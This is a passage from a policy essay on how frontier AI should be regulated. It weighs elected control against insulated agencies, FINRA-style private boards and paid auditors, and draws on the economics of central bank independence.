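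Cas Mudde, a Dutch political scientist, applies similar reasoning to populist parties. *Populism: A Very Short Introduction* (2017), which he wrote with Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser, describes populism as "an illiberal democratic response to undemocratic liberalism". When mainstream parties stop contesting an issue, or leave it to unelected bodies, populists gain support by bringing it back into politics. Mudde does not recommend this response, which he calls illiberal because populists claim to speak for the whole people and have little patience with courts or minorities that stand in their way. His essay *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004) argues that populist voters mostly want a government that delivers what they want without their having to spend much time on politics.

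The philosopher Cristina Lafont would ask far more of citizens. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she opposes what she calls blind deference, in which citizens must obey decisions without being able to check or influence the reasons for them. She accepts that people rely on experts, as long as they can hold those experts to account. She also rejects giving the final say to randomly selected citizens' assemblies, because everyone else would have to defer just as blindly. Her practical argument is that a policy works only if people live by it, and the public won't follow experts who move ahead without persuading it.

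Decisions based on secret evidence do badly on Lafont's test, whoever makes them. An independent agency that blocked a model on classified grounds would fail it, and so did the June order against Anthropic, even though an elected president's cabinet issued it. An insulated agency that published its evidence, heard objections and had to answer them would do better than either, so Lafont's argument supports elected control less than her criticism of experts might suggest.

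If insulation provokes populist backlash, insulated agencies should face attacks on their right to decide more often than ministries that make equally unpopular decisions. Populist parties should gain more support where governments have delegated more, and agencies that give the public a way to contest their decisions should provoke less hostility. A rival explanation is that leaders attack agencies because the agencies limit their power, whether or not voters care. The dismissals at the FTC fit this explanation better, because there was no popular campaign against the commissioners. The prediction cannot yet be tested directly on AI, because no country has put frontier AI under a strongly insulated regulator.

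### Sanders's department and Thune's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before release, Roll Call reported. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils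 bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

The bill follows the democratic argument closely. Congress would make the largest value judgement itself, by banning superintelligence, and a board of experts would only advise. Casar defended the mandatory rules by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. Some current models arguably already match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so someone would have to decide whether they were illegal. That would probably be the head of the new department, a cabinet secretary whom the President could dismiss. Under the present administration, Sanders's bill would give this power to an appointee of a President who calls fears about AI safety a hoax.

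Sanders's earlier proposal kept more power in Congress. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, March 2026) would have halted the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted legislation to protect the public from AI. Under the September bill, the department's rules would end the pause instead. A secretary who thought the danger exaggerated could write weak rules and let development resume without another vote in Congress.

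Thune has been working on a milder bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drew these terms from a Reuters report and noted that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The draft would also override state AI laws.

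Thune himself worries about giving the executive too much power. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wanted the Commerce Department to have authority to write AI rules. Thune resisted this (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*) and also wanted pre-release testing to be voluntary. However, an official who can block a model but can't write general rules may have more discretion as a result. A written rule applies to every company and normally goes through public comment first, while a decision to block one model can come without warning, as happened to Anthropic in June. The duty of care and the right to go to court would limit this discretion, though a court case could easily last longer than the model's commercial life.

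### The FTC's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is an early example of how an agency under full presidential control treats AI companies. The investigation began in summer 2026, and in mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

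An agency whose commissioners serve at the President's pleasure can be energetic. The agency here took up the subject of safety incidents even though the President had dismissed the fears about them. It also investigated OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which makes the investigation look less like part of the administration's quarrel with one company.

It is less clear that presidential control caused the energy. The FTC had already opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, when its commissioners still had removal protection. Issuing subpoenas also takes fairly little effort. A better test would be whether the agency brings a case against a company the President likes or, when the evidence is weak, drops a case against one he dislikes. By early December it had done neither in public. Its chairman also helps to lead the President's Super Intelligence Force, which seeks cooperation from the same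 companies, so the chairman has an interest in how its negotiations go as well as in whether anyone broke the law.

The FTC's powers matter as much as its leadership. It is using its authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which is suited to cases against a company that made false promises about safety but would be harder to use against one that promised little. Deciding whether a truthful company should release a dangerous model is a different task, and the subpoenas and demands for testimony are not evidence that the FTC could do it well.

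### Short horizons, lobbying and favouritism

Supporters of insulated agencies reply that politicians think about the next election, listen to companies that can afford lobbyists, and reward their friends.

There is good evidence that voters encourage politicians to think short term. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the President's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. AI safety rules are also mostly a form of preparation, so voters may undervalue them too.

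Congress's behaviour in 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. Until the weekend of 12 September, much of Washington's AI debate was about data centres and the electricity they use, according to Kight and colleagues. Then warnings from a departing Anthropic researcher and several chief executives set off what Kight and colleagues called a panic, mostly among Democrats. Yet Thune's bill had still not been reintroduced on 23 September, and House Republican leaders gave no sign of staying in session to work on AI. Short horizons affect the executive's own experts too. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) noted that Chris Fall left after three months as director of the Commerce Department's AI testing body, but it gave no reason for his departure.

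Still, fear of voters does not always make politicians lenient. Two months before an election, Sanders and Casar proposed large, immediate sacrifices to guard against a long-term danger. Elected politicians seem able to act on such a danger once it is vivid enough, but that condition is a serious limitation if the first vivid event is a catastrophe.

The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that both AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff their views on the Senate draft before the public could read it. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* cited Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, whose sources said that disagreements with Anthropic later put the senators' agreement on hold. If they are right, one company delayed a bill that the leader of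 the Senate wanted. But Anthropic wanted to require public disclosure of risks, so it was not simply asking for weaker rules. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, but after the June order it had reasons other than avoiding safety rules to fear that department.

Companies would still lobby if an insulated agency set the rules. They would lobby Congress over the statute creating the agency, and then lobby the agency itself, where fewer journalists would be watching. Legislators at least have to vote in public, although the private talks over the Senate draft show how much can happen before they vote.

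Favouritism is the most damaging charge, at least against presidential control. Trump's executive order of 2 June stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls a stark contradiction. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reconsider when it withdrew the controls. Voters could see whom to blame, as Chief Justice Roberts says they should, but without a published standard they could not tell whether the president deserved the blame.

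A legislature is less exposed to this charge because it can write one rule for every developer above a given size and let the courts enforce it. But somebody has to apply the rule to each new model, and since *Slaughter* that person will almost always answer to the President. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) therefore reads Trump's post about a strong president as a warning about who would really run any new AI agency, including those that Sanders, Thune and the Treasury propose. Thune could reduce the risk by writing more of the standard into the statute, but Congress would then have to keep revising it as the models changed.

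## The case for standards boards and auditors outside government

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the head of almost any federal agency that might regulate AI, but not the director of a private auditing firm or the trustees of a charity. Several lawyers and technology executives therefore want private bodies to do part of a regulator's work under government supervision. Some would have private auditors check whether developers follow government rules. Others would have a private board also write the rules and punish developers that break them.

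### Insulation by contract

The case for private auditors predates *Slaughter* and used to rest on pay and speed, since a private firm can offer high salaries and change its methods quickly. Wilf-Townsend adds the argument of political insulation. Political appointees can direct a federal agency's staff every day, but they would deal with a licensed auditor mainly when its licence came up for renewal. If the government could end an auditor's contract only through a formal process, no official could stop its work with a letter on a Friday evening, the way the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June.

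Auditors would also give the public a second opinion. In June, outsiders had to weigh the government's claims, based on evidence it would not disclose, against the denials of a company with an obvious interest in the answer. An auditor that had tested the same model could have said which account was closer to the truth. It would not need legal power to contradict a cabinet secretary, but it would need permission to publish its findings.

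Wilf-Townsend would make the system only partly independent, leaving national security reviews to the executive and keeping a federal agency in charge overall. He also concedes that a badly designed system of private auditors could easily be worse than a good public agency. It is hard, for example, to decide how long an auditor's licence should last, because a short licence lets an administration threaten an auditor whose findings it dislikes, while a long one protects careless auditors as well as honest ones.

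### The accounting model

Gadinis thinks AI developers already do much of what a regulator would ask. They publish frameworks naming the capabilities that would stop a launch, and they let outsiders test models before release. He thinks they lack a shared written standard and an independent auditor who checks whether each company has met it. He argues that accountants solved the same problem decades ago.

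In 1973 the accounting profession's bodies set up a committee in London to write international rules for company accounts. For a quarter of a century it was what Gadinis calls a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a reorganisation separated the people who wrote the standards from the industry that paid for them. Members of the new board worked full time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

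The accountants gave up control because the SEC was withholding something they wanted. AI developers would need a comparable incentive, most obviously access to the American market or protection from lawsuits.

The board's independence has also failed under pressure. In October 2008, as banks were collapsing, EU leaders threatened to override one of its rules on valuing financial assets. Politicians could not fire the board's members, but they could stop applying its standards. In response to the threat, the board changed the rule within days and without its usual public consultation, letting banks avoid reporting some of their losses.

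The auditors are the weaker half of the analogy, because companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After Enron, an energy company whose accounts Arthur Andersen had approved, collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board was formally a private non-profit, but a private legal form does little for independence when public officials choose the people in charge, and the SEC appointed the board's members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal. In July 2025 the SEC's chairman asked the board's chair to step down, and she did.

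### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public supervisor, in this case the SEC. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, and a broker can hardly do business without joining. It can fine or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Its board has twelve public governors and ten from the industry (Thomas, 2026). Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* proposed a version for AI in April, and Google adopted the idea in June.

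On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body, funded mostly by industry, to set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Independent experts, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, would hold most of the board's seats, according to Axios'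 *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raised a similar concern and asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like licensing, saw merit in it. The heads of the leading companies disagreed, though. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with those of Amodei, who wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start, and Altman, who wanted an international forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

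Within days, journalists learned that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped draft. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) said that the new body would report to the SEC, citing people familiar with the matter. It was unclear who would fund the body or what tests it would run. Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official, but he gave no source. The SEC account is better supported, though the plan may have changed after the July article, which described it as subject to change.

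Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss SEC commissioners as easily as Treasury officials, so the choice of supervisor matters less for independence than it used to, and competence is the more important consideration. The SEC has supervised self-regulatory organisations for decades, but Thomas points out that it lacks technical expertise and security clearance arrangements to judge a model's cyber or biological dangers.

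The administration drafted an executive order to create the organisation and circulated it internally. The order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The arrangements Trump adopted in the autumn put officials in charge instead. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, noted in mid-October that the government had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it left room for a self-regulatory body. The Super Intelligence Force's December deadline for developers to hire external auditors adopts one part of the private model but not the independent board.

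The Long-Term Stock Exchange has since tried another approach, filing proposed AI safety standards with the SEC on 1 December. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the standards would require companies to have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined every year, with public reporting. American exchanges are already self-regulatory organisations, so the standards need no new law. But an exchange's listing rules bind only the companies that list on it, and a developer that found them burdensome could list elsewhere.

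### Who would have the last word

Thomas has worked out the most detailed design. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to comply, though foreign companies would have no vote. The board's independent governors would outnumber its industry governors by two or three, and each would need the support of a majority in both groups. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the board, which would make it harder for any one developer to use its contribution as leverage. If the board failed to write a rule its supervisor requested, the supervisor could impose one.

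Thomas believes that the President could not remove this board's members. The accounting oversight board's history gives some reason for doubt. If Congress created the AI board, named its first members and made its rules binding, a court might decide that its members, like the accounting board's, were government officers. FINRA is safer from such a ruling because the government does not appoint its governors.

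The private nondelegation doctrine also limits private boards, because it bars Congress from letting a private body bind others unless a public authority keeps control. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected the firm's broader challenge.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks this requirement for government supervision will gradually defeat the purpose of a private standards body. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026) recounts how the 1934 Securities Exchange Act left the exchanges substantial discretion to govern themselves. William Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after self-regulation had proved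 inadequate, Congress gave the SEC more power to review and rewrite the exchanges' rules. Frazier expects government control over an AI body to grow in the same way. The body's decisions may be unconstitutional if its supervisor has little control, but tighter control will slow it down with approvals and appeals. He would prefer several small bodies, each attached to a federal agency that knows one type of risk, and would let only the government block an AI model.

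A private board can protect testers and their findings from political pressure, but a supervisor whom the President can dismiss would still make the final decision to block a model. This seriously limits the case for going outside the state. The supervisor could overturn an unfavourable ruling on appeal to help a favoured company, though it would have to contradict a written finding, and no such finding existed in June.

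### Markets, liability and state laws

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, each developer would have to buy oversight from one of several competing private regulators licensed by the government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary alternative, in which developers certified by a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

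| Design | Who writes the detailed rules | Must developers take part? | Government's main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | One industry-funded board | Not at first, under Hassabis's plan | Approves rules and hears appeals |
| Accounting-style board | One full-time board without industry ties | Where a government adopts the standards | Veto over appointments |
| Regulatory market | Competing private regulators | Yes | Sets outcomes and licenses regulators |
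| Private governance | Authorised private bodies | No, but certification limits liability | Authorises and oversees the bodies |

Competition gives private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests, but also a reason to be lenient, because developers choose which regulator to hire. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check results and withdraw licences from regulators that fail. This works when failures are frequent enough to count, but a regulator that was careless about catastrophic risk might have a perfect record for years before a catastrophe happened. Ball's plan would reduce the fear of lawsuits for developers with a certificate. That fear is one of the few pressures on developers at present, so certification has to do more for safety than the deterrent it replaces.

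The states have started with auditors. Illinois was the first to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut is setting up a pilot programme in which state-approved verification organisations assess AI systems. Gadinis reports that California took steps in September 2026 to register AI auditors, but objects that they still have no common standard to audit against. *Slaughter* does not apply to state officials, so a state could give the people who supervise its auditors protection from dismissal, though Congress could still override the state's law.

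### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to undergo environmental audits, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly placed about half the plants under a new system that assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other engineers repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

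Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the way plants hired and paid them was a large part of the problem.

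The experiment supports paying AI auditors from a common fund and not letting developers choose them. How much each change would help is uncertain, because the researchers introduced them together. Checking an auditor's work would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where a second engineer could put a probe into the same chimney. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Two honest teams might reach different results, which would make a dishonest result harder to detect. However they are paid, auditors may also hope for later jobs at one of the few companies they inspect.

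Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when nobody fixes the incentives. Before 2008, banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. The agencies' models also contributed to the failure, because they badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. An honest AI auditor with a poor test could make a similar mistake.

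In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors to plants. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it. Industry can weaken a remedy before it takes effect, even soon after a disaster.

FINRA has a similar reputation for leniency. Kahn cites a former FINRA head of enforcement who said that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. He also cites the consulting firm SLCG, which found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. An AI body would probably be more vulnerable to capture, because FINRA can withstand losing one of its thousands of members, while an AI body might have only a handful.

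Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money away from the standards. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, neutral funders would pay for the work of defining "safe", and research institutes and civil rights groups would carry out the evaluations. The article does not specify who the neutral funders would be. If Congress paid, politicians would regain some of the influence that keeping this work outside government was meant to remove.

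### A private body as a populist target

Populists can attack a private regulator both because its members are unelected experts and because companies pay for their work. Sanders's complaint about "Big Tech oligarchs" and Hegseth's about "unelected tech executives" would both apply to a board that Google and OpenAI helped fund.

FINRA has critics on both the left and the right. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has repeatedly accused it of serving brokers more than investors. *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), the Heritage Foundation's programme for a Republican president, proposed abolishing it. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an attack on self-regulatory organisations as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". But these critics are politicians, commentators and think tanks, and FINRA has survived them. It may be safe partly because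 few people outside finance have heard of it, a protection that a body able to delay the next popular AI model would not have.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a problem of legitimacy. They predict that the public would not trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They also expect allied governments to hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as an international authority. They propose reserving seats for allies and public-interest groups and protecting funding for assessments of AI's effects on people's rights. Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, worries that the rules might benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He would let self-regulation handle only part of the task.

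A broader remit might win more public trust, but it would weaken the argument for delegating. Many decisions about jobs and inequality are redistributive, and Majone wanted to leave such decisions to elected politicians. A private board that ruled on them would be making political choices with even less public authority than a federal agency has. It could instead study AI's effects on jobs and inequality and publish its findings, which would address some of the concern at less risk.

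A hostile President cannot simply replace the members of a private board, as he could those of a federal agency. He could still tell the board's supervisor to reject its rules, or ask Congress to repeal its powers. An industry-funded body is probably easier to discredit than a public agency but somewhat harder to take over. This judgement rests on analogy, since no country has yet put such a body in charge of frontier AI.

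In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy supports the FINRA model but would make any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Opponents would then have a regular chance to demand changes and less need to campaign for abolition. But developers who disliked the rules could wait for them to expire.

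## Whether AI oversight resembles monetary policy: the central bank record

The claim that insulated officials can keep a promise to block unsafe AI models, while politicians cannot, comes from monetary economics. Economists formalized the underlying argument in the 1970s and 1980s, many governments then made their central banks more independent, and decades of inflation data are now available to test it. No other part of the case for an insulated AI regulator has such a long record. The record's relevance to AI depends on how closely releasing an AI model resembles setting an interest rate.

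### Promises that governments want to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believed this, they would stay away. But people can see that once enough houses are standing, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent. It is best to make today but tempting to break later, so others do not believe it.

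The government in this example wants what its citizens want and takes the whole future into account. Houses still end up in the wrong place, because the government decides about dams after people have decided where to build. Time inconsistency is therefore a different problem from politicians thinking only about the next election, since a far-sighted government would have it too.

Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, real wages fall, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls for a while. A government that has promised stable prices is therefore tempted to create some inflation once wages are set. Workers know this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

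### A worked example

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, wrote society's loss in a form simple enough to work out by hand:

L = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a measures how much society dislikes inflation, and b measures how much it gains when inflation is higher than expected. A lower L is better, and a negative L is a net gain.

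If a = 1 and b = 4, each extra point of inflation brings a benefit of 4 once people have formed their expectations, while its cost rises with the inflation rate. The government gains by raising inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a = 4 per cent. The public can work this out too, so it expects 4 per cent. Because the inflation surprises nobody, output does not rise, and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of 0.

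| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bound to zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Government surprises a trusting public | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| Government free to choose, and the public knows it | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Banker who acts as if a = 2 | 2% | 2% | 2 |

Barro and Gordon also looked for a way to make the promise believable without new institutions. They assumed that a government that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for a year. In the example, breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain of 8 this year and a loss of 8 next year. Governments value next year a little less than this one, so they will break that promise, but they can keep a less ambitious one. The lowest inflation a government can credibly promise is about 0.2 per cent if it values next year's losses at 90 per cent of this year's, and about 1.3 per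 cent if it values them at half. Short horizons therefore make the problem worse, although they do not cause it.

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) proposes the solution in the last row of the table, which is to give the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. A banker who acts as if a = 2 chooses 2 per cent inflation. People expect this, so the loss, measured by society's own preferences, is ½ × 2² = 2. With these numbers, an even stricter banker would do better. But Rogoff's fuller model includes shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, that raise both prices and unemployment. A banker who cared only about inflation would respond by letting unemployment rise sharply. The best banker therefore gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

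The arrangement works only if the government cannot easily overrule or replace the banker once people have signed their wage contracts. Fixed terms and protection from removal serve this purpose.

Even so, the theory alone does not justify an independent central bank. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, pointed out that Kydland and Prescott had argued for a fixed rule, which a technical institute could apply without any independence. The case for giving discretion to an insulated official depends on there being shocks that no simple rule can cover. Debelle and Fischer also separated goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose only the means. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government specified its goals precisely.

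A government that can set a precise inflation goal may not need an unusually strict central banker. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proved that, under certain conditions, a bank with society's preferences and a suitably low inflation target could remove the excess inflation without making employment more volatile. In the worked example, the government would tell the bank to aim four points below the rate society wants, and the bank's temptation to allow more inflation would raise the actual rate to zero.

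Governments took up these ideas quickly. Reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this research, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two won the Nobel prize in economics.

### Did independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank, but growth and unemployment were much the same either way. This is what the model predicts, and it suggested that independence could lower inflation without hurting growth or employment.

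A correlation among sixteen countries could easily have other explanations. A public that hates inflation may both vote for governments that avoid it and insist on an independent central bank, in which case the bank's legal status explains little. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly objects that such studies may have found only the proximate reason for low inflation. It adds that some of them mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, when central banks behave differently. Debelle and Fischer noted that the correlation disappeared in a sample that included poorer countries.

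A law making a central bank independent may have little effect where nobody can make a ruler obey it. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995, with no visible effect on what the government did with money afterwards. In Britain, inflation was already low before the Bank of England became independent, which left little to improve. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, used both examples to argue that independence should matter most in countries between these extremes, where politicians face some constraints but not many. Their data broadly fitted this pattern, but they warned that it didn't prove independence was the cause, because governments often introduced independence as part of a larger package against inflation.

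*Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) uses much better data than earlier studies. It scores the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and tracks inflation for years after each reform. It estimates that moving from the least independent quarter of countries to the most independent quarter eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 points in developing ones. This is strong evidence against the claim that independence works only in rich countries, and the paper's statistical methods partly separate cause from correlation.

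Other studies of rich countries found that independence mattered less. Parkin (2014), in *The Effects of Central Bank Independence and Inflation Targeting On Macroeconomic Performance*, found that independence lowered inflation in 26 advanced economies but that adopting an explicit inflation target had a larger effect. A study of 37 advanced economies, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), found no significant effect of independence, while good performance was associated with the general quality of a country's institutions.

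The claim that central bank independence lowers inflation without reducing output is also doubtful. Debelle and Fischer found that countries with more independent central banks lost more output in recessions. Germany's Bundesbank was the model of an independent and trusted bank. If credibility reduced the output lost to disinflation, Germany should have lost less than the United States in the early 1980s, but it lost about twice as much for each point by which inflation fell.

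Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, but by an uncertain amount and perhaps by less than a clear target does. This matters for AI because an AI regulator could be independent without having a clear target.

### Nixon and the Federal Reserve

Comparisons between countries cannot show what happens when a particular politician pressures a particular central bank. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Many such contacts are innocent, since a president in a recession may just want advice. But in 1971 Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and his friend Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman, reportedly gave in.

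Drechsel built a statistical model that treats the surge of contacts in late 1971 as mainly political pressure and estimates how such pressure affects the economy. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade. There is little sign of any gain in output and none in employment, which is about as close as anyone has come, outside the worked example, to observing inflation with no economic benefit.

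The model assumes that political pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices, so the direction of the price effect is an assumption rather than a finding. The findings are the size and persistence of that effect and the absence of a gain in output. The estimates also depend heavily on one president, although adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s produces similar results.

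Burns and his fellow governors already had legal protection against dismissal. That protection doesn't stop a chairman from trying to please the President, and a President can look for such a person when filling the post. *(In)dependent Central Banks*, by Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, found that appointments of central bank governors have become more politically motivated since the 1980s, while many countries increased their banks' operational independence. For an AI regulator, who is appointed matters at least as much as how well the law protects them, and a President could use long terms to keep loyal officials in place after leaving office.

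### What independent banks got wrong

In the model, monetary policy is a choice of one number. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks also bought government bonds on a huge scale with newly created money to hold down long-term interest rates, a practice called quantitative easing. The Federal Reserve's securities holdings grew from roughly $800 billion in 2005 to $6.4 trillion in 2025, according to FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence*, which calls for legal limits on such purchases.

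Quantitative easing may well have helped weak economies. Wachtel and Blejer (2020) observed that it also raised the price of financial assets, which mostly belong to the rich, while people with ordinary savings accounts earned next to nothing. OMFIF's *Building the bridge between authorities* notes that the British Treasury has indemnified the Bank of England's purchases from the beginning, so taxpayers bear the risk of losses. An elected government would have had to defend redistribution on this scale at an election, and the central banks' role in it made them an easy target for populist critics.

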